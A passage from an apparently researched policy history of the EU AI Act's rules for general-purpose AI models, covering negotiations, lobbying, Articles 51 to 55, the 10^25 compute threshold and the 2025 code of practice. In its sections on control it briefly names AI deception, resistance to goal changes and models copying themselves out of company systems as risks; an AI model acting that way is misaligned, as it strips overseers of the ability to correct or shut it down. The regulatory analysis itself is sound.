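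The Czech presidency wrote the final version in the second half of 2022. Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), all the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, could apply to general-purpose systems, but only once the Commission had adapted them in a separate legal act. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the AI Act entered into force to do this, and national governments would have a say in the separate act. Providers that excluded all high-risk uses would still be exempt.

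The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved this text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text unchanged on 6 December. In the Council's press release (Council of the EU, 2022), the Czech minister Ivan Bartoš praised the text's "delicate balance". The ministers' position is not evidence of how governments reacted to ChatGPT, because the text had been agreed before its release.

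### The Parliament after ChatGPT

In the European Parliament, two committees shared responsibility for the AI Act, and each appointed a rapporteur. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, represented the committee on the internal market and consumer protection. Dragoş Tudorache, who had chaired the special committee on AI, represented the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs. They published a draft report in April 2022, and MEPs proposed more than 3,000 amendments. The committees were supposed to vote in early 2023.

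ChatGPT disrupted this timetable. In February 2023 Benifei and Tudorache suggested adding systems that generate complex text without human oversight to the high-risk list. Axel Voss, who was following the file for the centre-right EPP, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. His objection had merit, because the same chatbot can produce a company newsletter or a forged medical report. The attempt to fit ChatGPT into the list of high-risk uses failed, and the rapporteurs turned to regulating the models themselves.

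On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others signed it within days. Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) quotes the signatories' warnings about misinformation and machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans. The signatories also wanted audited safety rules, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI.

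Twelve MEPs answered the pause letter on 17 April with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They were the two rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs and two MEPs who had drafted other committees' opinions, and they came from five political groups, ranging from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. They accepted what they called the pause letter's "core message", that powerful AI was developing fast enough to need "significant political attention". (Reuters quoted this as the stronger "significant political action".) They also agreed that if politicians did nothing, the technology could move further beyond people's ability to steer it.

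The MEPs rejected some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" without saying which ones. They "took note" of the proposed pause but did not call for one. They asked AI companies to "maintain control" over the AI they were building, and asked other countries, including non-democratic ones, to show restraint.

They also called on Ursula von der Leyen and the US president, Joe Biden, to convene a world summit to agree on principles for controlling very powerful AI. Neither did, and the British government held the first such summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

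The MEPs' most important promise was to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act. They said that the Act covered specific high-risk uses but needed complementary rules for powerful general-purpose systems. The signatories were negotiating the Act's text themselves, and their committees adopted the rules within a month.

Critics of the pause letter also pressed for stricter regulation. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted that the MEPs' letter followed an appeal by prominent AI experts to widen the Act. In a policy brief published a few days earlier, the AI Now Institute, the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru and about 50 others had argued that regulators should examine general-purpose AI throughout its development. They opposed letting developers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer, which was roughly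 what the Council's exception allowed.

### The article on foundation models

MEPs put the new duties in Article 28b. The article applied to any AI model trained "on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, according to the definition quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). The provider had to comply before putting the model on the market, whether it sold the model separately, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence.

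| Duty | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain |
| Data governance | Use only datasets that it has examined for suitable sources and possible bias |
| Performance and safety | Achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them |
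| Environment | Reduce energy use, resource use and waste |
| Documentation | Give companies that build on the model the technical information and instructions they need, and keep the documents for ten years |
| Quality management | Set up a system that ensures and records compliance |
| Registration | Enter the model in an EU database |
| Extra duties for generative AI | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training |

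This broke with the 2021 proposal, because the duties no longer depended on the model's intended use. The start-up with the recruitment product would receive the information it needed, and the chatbot's maker would have to look for bias in the training data even if it never mentioned recruitment.

The third duty included "corrigibility", a term from research on loss of control. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2020 MEPs had asked for a legal duty of this kind for high-risk AI. Now they wanted one for the model itself, including models with no high-risk purpose. But Article 28b did not define corrigibility and required only an "appropriate" level of it. No authority had to approve a model before its release. Providers could also do all the testing themselves, because the article mentioned independent experts only as an example of how to test a model.

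The article would also have imposed the same duties on every foundation model, from a small open-source model to the most powerful in the world. This was hard to justify if the aim was to control "very powerful AI". The negotiators returned to this problem in the autumn, when they worked out the final rules for general-purpose models.

In June 2023 Rishi Bommasani and three colleagues at Stanford graded ten models' compliance with 12 of the Parliament's requirements, giving up to four points for each. BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, came first with 36 points out of 48. GPT-4 got 25, and Luminous, made by the German company Aleph Alpha, got 5. Since the researchers used only public information, a low score could result from secrecy or bad practice. Still, the results suggest that most providers would have had to change their practices to comply, and that the requirements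 were achievable.

The two committees adopted the report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. *Substantial Changes Proposed to EU AI Act* (McElligott, 2023) lists the duties for generative models such as ChatGPT among the main changes. On 14 June the plenary adopted the Parliament's position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The plenary then sent the text back to the committees for negotiations with the Council.

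The main argument in the plenary was about facial recognition. The EPP tried and failed to let police use it live in some cases. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists the uses MEPs added to the ban, including all live biometric identification in public places and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as race or religion. The vote shows broad support for the whole package, but because the debate centred on facial recognition, it is weaker evidence of what each MEP thought about foundation models.

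### What industry asked for

Most companies wanted the law to keep regulating specific uses of AI rather than general-purpose systems as a whole. Before the Council's vote in December 2022, the employers' federation BusinessEurope argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It warned that Europe could lose access to such systems in high-risk areas, and that nobody knew how the rules would affect open-source software. It asked for an impact assessment first, which was fair because the Commission had only assessed the costs of a proposal without such rules.

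OpenAI made a similar case privately. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. *Time* magazine published the paper in June 2023 and noted that the Parliament's final text had not classed general-purpose AI as high-risk. OpenAI and many other companies had asked for that outcome, but they all faced Article 28b instead of the high-risk rules.

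Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly objected to the AI Act in London on 24 May 2023, saying that the company would try to comply but might stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

On 30 June, after the plenary vote, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken signed an open letter saying that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness and drive AI companies abroad. They wanted the law to state only broad principles for generative AI, with a body of experts to work out the details. Many of them ran companies that would buy AI models rather than build them. Article 28b would have given these buyers more information about the models, but they apparently cared more about having access to the best ones.

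### Extinction and present harms

On 30 May 2023, between the committee vote and the plenary vote, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman signed six days after his remarks in London. The statement contained no proposal for a particular law, and it came too late to influence Article 28b, where extinction is not among the risks that a provider had to consider.

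Critics had already objected to this kind of warning when the pause letter appeared. Gebru and three colleagues, with whom she had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, replied within days. They argued that AI was already causing harm, and listed the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, talk of all-powerful machines exaggerated what the products could do and drew attention away from the people who built and deployed them. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, held a milder version of this position. On the day of the plenary vote, she told the BBC that the risk of extinction might exist but was probably small, and that discrimination was the more pressing problem.

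Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. He thought it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

Judging by the Parliament's text, Hendrycks was right about the AI Act at this stage. In the same vote, MEPs widened the bans on biometric surveillance and added the first duties for foundation models. Most of those duties, such as checking data for bias, deal with harms that Gebru's side cared about, and Gebru herself had asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. The two camps wanted some of the same rules, though they disagreed about why such models were dangerous.

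Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, also studied the general public in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. People who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured opinions right after reading, and legislative negotiators, unlike survey participants, have a limited number of meetings and can trade one demand for another.

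The critics' suspicion of the companies is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had warned about extinction while lobbying against binding duties for its own models. Altman may still have been sincere, since someone can believe in a danger and also think a particular law is badly written. But the contrast gave MEPs good reason to look at what AI companies said about specific articles of the Act, and to give less weight to the statements the companies signed.

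## June 2023 to March 2024: the negotiation over the most capable models

In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered on 13 September, the Commission's president read MEPs the statement that had ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ANSA (2023) reported that she wanted a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. She spoke only briefly about the AI Act, calling it "already a blueprint for the whole world" and asking for its adoption as soon as possible, according to Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. The initiative was a plan to open the EU's supercomputers to AI companies.

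The warning had reached Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, but she proposed no new legal duty in response. Over the next three months, AI Act negotiators argued far more about whether strict rules would ruin European start-ups than about whether AI could kill everyone.

### Sorting models into tiers

Parliament and the Council began with positions that were hard to combine, and neither distinguished the most capable models from the rest. MEPs wanted one set of duties for every foundation model, while ministers wanted to extend the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems through a later legal act.

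The Commission suggested a two-tier approach to foundation models at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All developers of foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing. For the most capable models, the negotiators would consider further duties, such as evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

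Spain, which held the Council's presidency until the end of the year, brought a three-tier plan to the next trilogue on 24 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the plan. Every foundation model would have to meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, which Spain wanted to identify by the computing power used in training, would also undergo red-teaming by approved outsiders. The most widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered users, would have separate duties.

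Tiered rules appealed to people with different worries. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) counted both the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute among the groups that wanted requirements for foundation models, and several groups favoured tiers. It also quoted Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, who argued that a tiered law would let competitors to the big AI companies emerge "without onerous restrictions".

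On 7 November Spain added an enforcement plan, and a deal looked close. Under the plan, only the Commission would enforce certain duties on foundation models, and it could demand access to a model during an investigation, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

### The paper from France, Germany and Italy

Two days later, some governments in a Council working group opposed any rules for foundation models (Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*). France and Germany led the resistance. On 10 November Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because Spain no longer had a clear mandate (Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023)). Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that as they left the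 room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

The objectors explained their position on 18 November in a non-paper, an informal document that governments circulate to influence a negotiation. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) endorses the AI Act in general, on the understanding that it "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, the products people use, but opposed both a two-tier approach and "un-tested norms" for the models underneath those products.

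They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of binding rules. Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it.

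Developers would not face fines at first. If they repeatedly broke their transparency commitments during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could introduce penalties, but only after studying the failures and assessing the impact penalties would have.

The paper called only the model card mandatory. On a strict reading, a developer could have complied by publishing an accurate description of a dangerous model.

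The paper mattered because the three countries needed only one ally to block the law in the Council. Blocking a law takes four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three had nearly half. On 21 November Table.Media reported that there was no qualified majority in the Council for binding rules on the models. But the three could not impose their own plan without Parliament, and Voss wrote that Parliament could not accept it.

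For France, whose own presidency had drafted duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, this was a reversal.

TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes a compromise draft from the Commission, dated 19 November, that kept two tiers but made the extra requirements for the most powerful models a non-binding code of conduct. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, had already called the Council's emerging position "an absolute no go". The negotiators met on 27 November but made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. They had one trilogue left before Spain's presidency ended, and a European election was due in June 2024.

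### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, was founded in April 2023, after France had drafted its 2022 articles. It had 22 employees when it became the French government's preferred example of a company the AI Act could destroy. Cédric O, one of its owners and advisers, had been Emmanuel Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs, and had said in office that "we need more regulation". In June 2023 he helped organise the executives' letter against the Parliament's text, and in October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral.

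Aleph Alpha, the German company whose Luminous model had come last in the Stanford researchers' grading, had similar access in Berlin. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted 12 meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, shared a panel in October with Robert Habeck, the economy minister. "Use cases yes, but foundational technology not at all," Andrulis said about regulation. Habeck explained the government's worry at another event, saying that Europe would gain little from having the best rules if it had no AI companies of its own.

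Aleph Alpha was more accommodating in writing than its founder was. It and two other companies joined the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, which rejected Spain's tiers but proposed other binding rules. Every developer would have to document its model and do its own red-teaming. Developers who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have few other obligations, while those who kept their models closed would also need outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. Less than four weeks later, the German government signed a paper proposing much lighter requirements.

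Corporate Europe Observatory says the two start-ups "tipped the scales". Its evidence is their access, the timing and the similarity of the arguments. It also quotes Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, who boasted after a dinner with Macron that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. This is good evidence that officials listened to start-ups, but both governments already had an industrial policy to protect. In June, Macron had promised €500 million for AI "champions", and Germany was nearly doubling its public funding for AI research. The companies probably strengthened a position that ministers were already inclined to take.

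American companies wanted the same outcome and had much larger lobbying operations. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a €15 million investment, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The suspicion rested on the timing and on a feeling among people involved in the talks that the big companies had gone quiet towards the end, neither of which proves an arrangement.

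### The December deal

The last trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators provisionally settled the rules on foundation models in a first session of 22 hours, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. They spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, later put the total at 38 hours, the longest trilogue in EU history.

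The final Act includes the codes the three governments wanted, but they supplement binding rules instead of replacing them. It also contains the two tiers the governments had opposed. Corporate Europe Observatory still considered the result a success for the governments, because most models would escape most of the duties MEPs had wanted. Comparing the June 2023 text with the final Act supports both this view and the view that the governments made concessions.

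| Parliament's duty for all foundation models, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Examine training data for suitable sources and bias | Replaced by documentation and a public summary of the data |
| Test performance and safety | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Achieve appropriate corrigibility | Dropped |
| Reduce energy use | Reduced to a record of energy use |
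| Inform companies that build on the model | Kept, with an exception for open-source models |
| Run a quality management system | Dropped |
| Register the model in an EU database | Replaced by a public list of models with systemic risk |
| Summarise copyrighted training material (generative AI only) | Widened to all training content of all general-purpose models |

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable" for his company, and Andrulis said it was "fine". They had good reason to be content, because the stricter rules burdened a competitor. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was large enough to fall under them. All the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024.

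Breton told MEPs that the rules on general-purpose models had been their initiative, and that an AI law without such rules would not have worked. This gave MEPs slightly too much credit, since the French and Czech presidencies had both drafted provisions in 2022. But in the autumn of 2023 it was Parliament that insisted on binding rules for the models themselves.

### What Articles 51 to 55 require

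The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" where MEPs had written "foundation model". Article 53 applies to all such models. As the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, a provider has to:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own duties
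- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model gets a legal right to information about that model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

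The stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, such a risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Under Article 51, a model enters this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission may make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

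Annex XIII lists seven criteria for such decisions, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The annex presumes that a model has high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number meets the criterion for market reach but does not by itself put the model in the stricter tier.

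The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. The provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models in the tier.

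Article 55 then adds four duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack, which matters because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards.

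Article 55 has providers do the testing themselves, without requiring an outside evaluator or approval before release. Providers may show that they comply by following a code of practice, which came out in 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that since 2 August 2026, officials have been able to act when dialogue with a provider fails. They can demand information or access to the model, order measures to reduce risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. France, Germany and Italy had wanted the rules to start without fines.

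### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust them. This gives a standard estimate:

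training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That comes to 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024 and which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

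Whether a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations depends on both its size and the amount of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. It would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

The formula covers only the main training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also counts the generation of synthetic training data and later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning. A developer whose estimate is just under 10^25 may therefore be over the threshold. The European Commission estimates that reaching it costs tens of millions of euros, so most small companies are well below it.

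The European AI Forum and its three co-signatories made the case against such a threshold in October 2023. They argued that the amount of computation has no bearing on a model's risk and does not correlate with its capabilities, that the number would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get round it. (They also described the measure as operations per second, which is the speed of a computer. The Act counts the total.)

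The claim about capabilities goes too far, because training compute is only a rough guide. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, which is why developers have spent heavily on it, and Llama 3.1 is far more capable than GPT-3. But better methods can let a developer match last year's best model with a fraction of the computation. A small model trained on data about pathogens could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each answer, without adding to the training total.

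The Act's drafters conceded part of this. Recital 111 describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, calls the threshold initial and says benchmarks should supplement it. Compute also has a practical advantage, because a developer can calculate it before training ends, while capability tests need a model to test, and the recital acknowledges that the full range of a model's abilities may become clearer only after release. Mistakes can be corrected, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and a provider can contest the status of one above it. The Commission can also consider a model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines this measure for the Commission's research centre.

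The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

It is unclear whether the threshold of 10^25 operations should rise or fall. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, since a model can now be dangerous with less compute. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve and one trained with 10^25 operations becomes ordinary. Raising it keeps the AI Office's workload manageable but is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become harmless when a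 better one appears. The Commission has said the list may change over time partly because society adapts to more advanced models. Such adaptation is plausible for software flaws that defenders can repair, but less so for pathogens.

### Control and alignment in the text

The European Commission's *Recital 110* contains the clearest reference to loss of control. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible systemic risk, along with models copying themselves or training other models. The list also covers major accidents, help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination. Under the recital, the size of the risk depends partly on a model's autonomy and its access to tools.

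Recitals create no duties, but recital 110 has more legal weight than the reference to superintelligence in the 2017 robotics resolution, because it helps courts interpret Article 55. That article obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the recital helps a court decide which risks are systemic. A provider of a very capable model that never examined whether people could lose control of it would have trouble showing that it had complied.

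The obligation is still vague. The drafters attributed the concern about control to "international approaches" and did not define control or alignment. Nothing in Articles 51 to 55 requires that people be able to shut a model down. The "stop" button elsewhere in the Act is for high-risk systems. MEPs had wanted corrigibility for every foundation model, but it was dropped in the talks.

The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company might use its most powerful model internally for months before selling it, for example to help build the next one. The duty to assess risks from "development" suggests that the rules cover this period, but the exclusion suggests that they don't. This hardly matters for bias in a commercial chatbot, but a loss of control could begin inside the company before the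 model is sold.

### The vote of 13 March 2024

According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), Dragoş Tudorache told MEPs in the debate on 12 March to prepare for artificial general intelligence, which he described as AI more intelligent than a human. He said it would raise "even existential questions" and called the Act "a first answer" to them. He wanted the EU's AI Office to work with its American and British counterparts so that they could respond together to unforeseen developments.

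Brando Benifei, the other rapporteur, talked about discrimination, workers' rights, deepfakes and copyright. Voss had rejected the three governments' paper in November but was unenthusiastic about the resulting law. He said it would suit a leading AI nation, which the EU was not, and warned against the EU becoming the world's authority for parking tickets. He asked the AI Office to clarify the wording quickly.

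MEPs adopted the Act the next day by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's roll call shows how each political group voted.

| Group | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 129 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80 | 2 | 7 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 |
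| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 38 | 8 | 13 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Non-attached members | 20 | 7 | 9 |

The Act received 24 more votes in favour and 18 more against than in the vote of June 2023, while abstentions fell by almost half. The Left was the only group in which most members voted against. Both groups to the right of the EPP mostly voted in favour, so the vote did not split simply between left and right. Of the 49 members who abstained, 19 were German. Of the 73 French members who voted, 65 supported the Act, which their government had tried to soften.

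Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reported that Markus Buchheit of the right-wing Alternative für Deutschland said his party supported regulating AI in principle but thought individual countries should do it. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate who sat with the Greens, objected that the exceptions for the police would let governments keep public places under permanent facial surveillance. Neither objection concerned the rules for the most capable models, which had nearly caused the law to fail four months earlier.

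## 2024 to 2026: delays to the AI Act and the dispute over liability

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost none of its obligations applied to companies yet. Legislators had phased them in over three years so that industry, national authorities and standards bodies could prepare. This schedule also gave critics time to seek changes, and the European elections of June 2024 had made Parliament more receptive to their demands.

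The centre-right EPP won the most seats, 188 of 720, while the Greens and the liberals of Renew Europe lost many of theirs. The EPP could now form a majority with the groups to its right instead of with the Socialists and liberals. In December 2024 Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician from the EPP, took charge of technology policy at the Commission.

### The competitiveness argument

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that Ursula von der Leyen had commissioned. He traced most of the productivity gap between the EU and the United States to technology. The causes he listed included about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He cited the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power as one example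 of excessive caution.

Draghi also blamed scarce capital and fragmented markets for the gap. The AI Act can't explain it, because the gap had opened long before any of the Act's duties applied. But companies plan investments years ahead, so a law can discourage investment before it takes effect.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered the next day that there would be no pause. In September Draghi proposed pausing only the high-risk rules, which is close to what the EU eventually did.

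The US government was also putting pressure on the EU. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Virkkunen said the Commission was simplifying its rules to help European companies, not because of American pressure.

The outcome mostly supports Virkkunen. The rules for the most capable models, which fall largely on American companies, took effect on schedule. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which would also have burdened many European manufacturers, banks and employers. American companies also benefit from that delay, but the high-risk rules were not their main complaint. In August 2026, Help Net Security still expected enforcement to add to the tension between Brussels and companies such as OpenAI and Google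 (*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it gives little detail on how, leaving that to a voluntary code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The duties began to apply on 2 August.

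Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all general-purpose models. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reproduces the Commission's guideline that a model capable of generating language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. Even GPT-3, from 2020, would qualify. The chapter on safety and security is only for models with systemic risk, a tier that normally starts at 10^25 operations.

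A company that signs the safety chapter has to write a framework for managing risk and apply it to each model in the tier, starting during development. The main steps are these:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks. Every signatory must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.
2. Test the model for these risks, usually with independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff.
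3. Compare the results with risk levels that the company set in advance, and proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. Add safeguards to the model and protect it against theft.
5. Send the AI Office a report that explains why releasing the model is justified.
6. Report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. A company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach, including a model that copies itself out of the company's systems.

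The code also defines loss of control, which the Act does not, as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The code was the first EU document to set out in some detail what AI companies should do about this risk.

The third step is the weakest because each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, but neither the Act nor the code sets a common limit. A careful company and a reckless one could both follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

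Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to earlier drafts of the code for a different reason. In March 2025 a group including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for Spain's Council presidency, wrote to Virkkunen after the latest draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The group called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code that Parliament would never vote on.

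Their objection about procedure had merit, since the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights. The protest had some effect. The final code requires companies to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but these threats are not among the four risks that every signatory must examine.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does so. Companies that follow the code are not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

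### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed a pause on 19 November 2025, less than five months after Regnier had ruled one out. It was part of a "digital omnibus", a package that amended several EU laws. The AI part became the AI Omnibus.

In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the AI Omnibus, legislators give two official reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and national authorities were slow to be set up. Both caused real problems for companies. The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, has to make it accurate enough, but without a standard it must guess what "enough" means, and in some countries it would not have known which authority to ask.

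Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the package a strategy to "deregulate to accelerate". He warned that biased models might deny people loans without their knowledge, as Euronews reported. Missing standards make compliance harder for companies, but delaying the rules would leave loan applicants exposed to biased credit models for longer.

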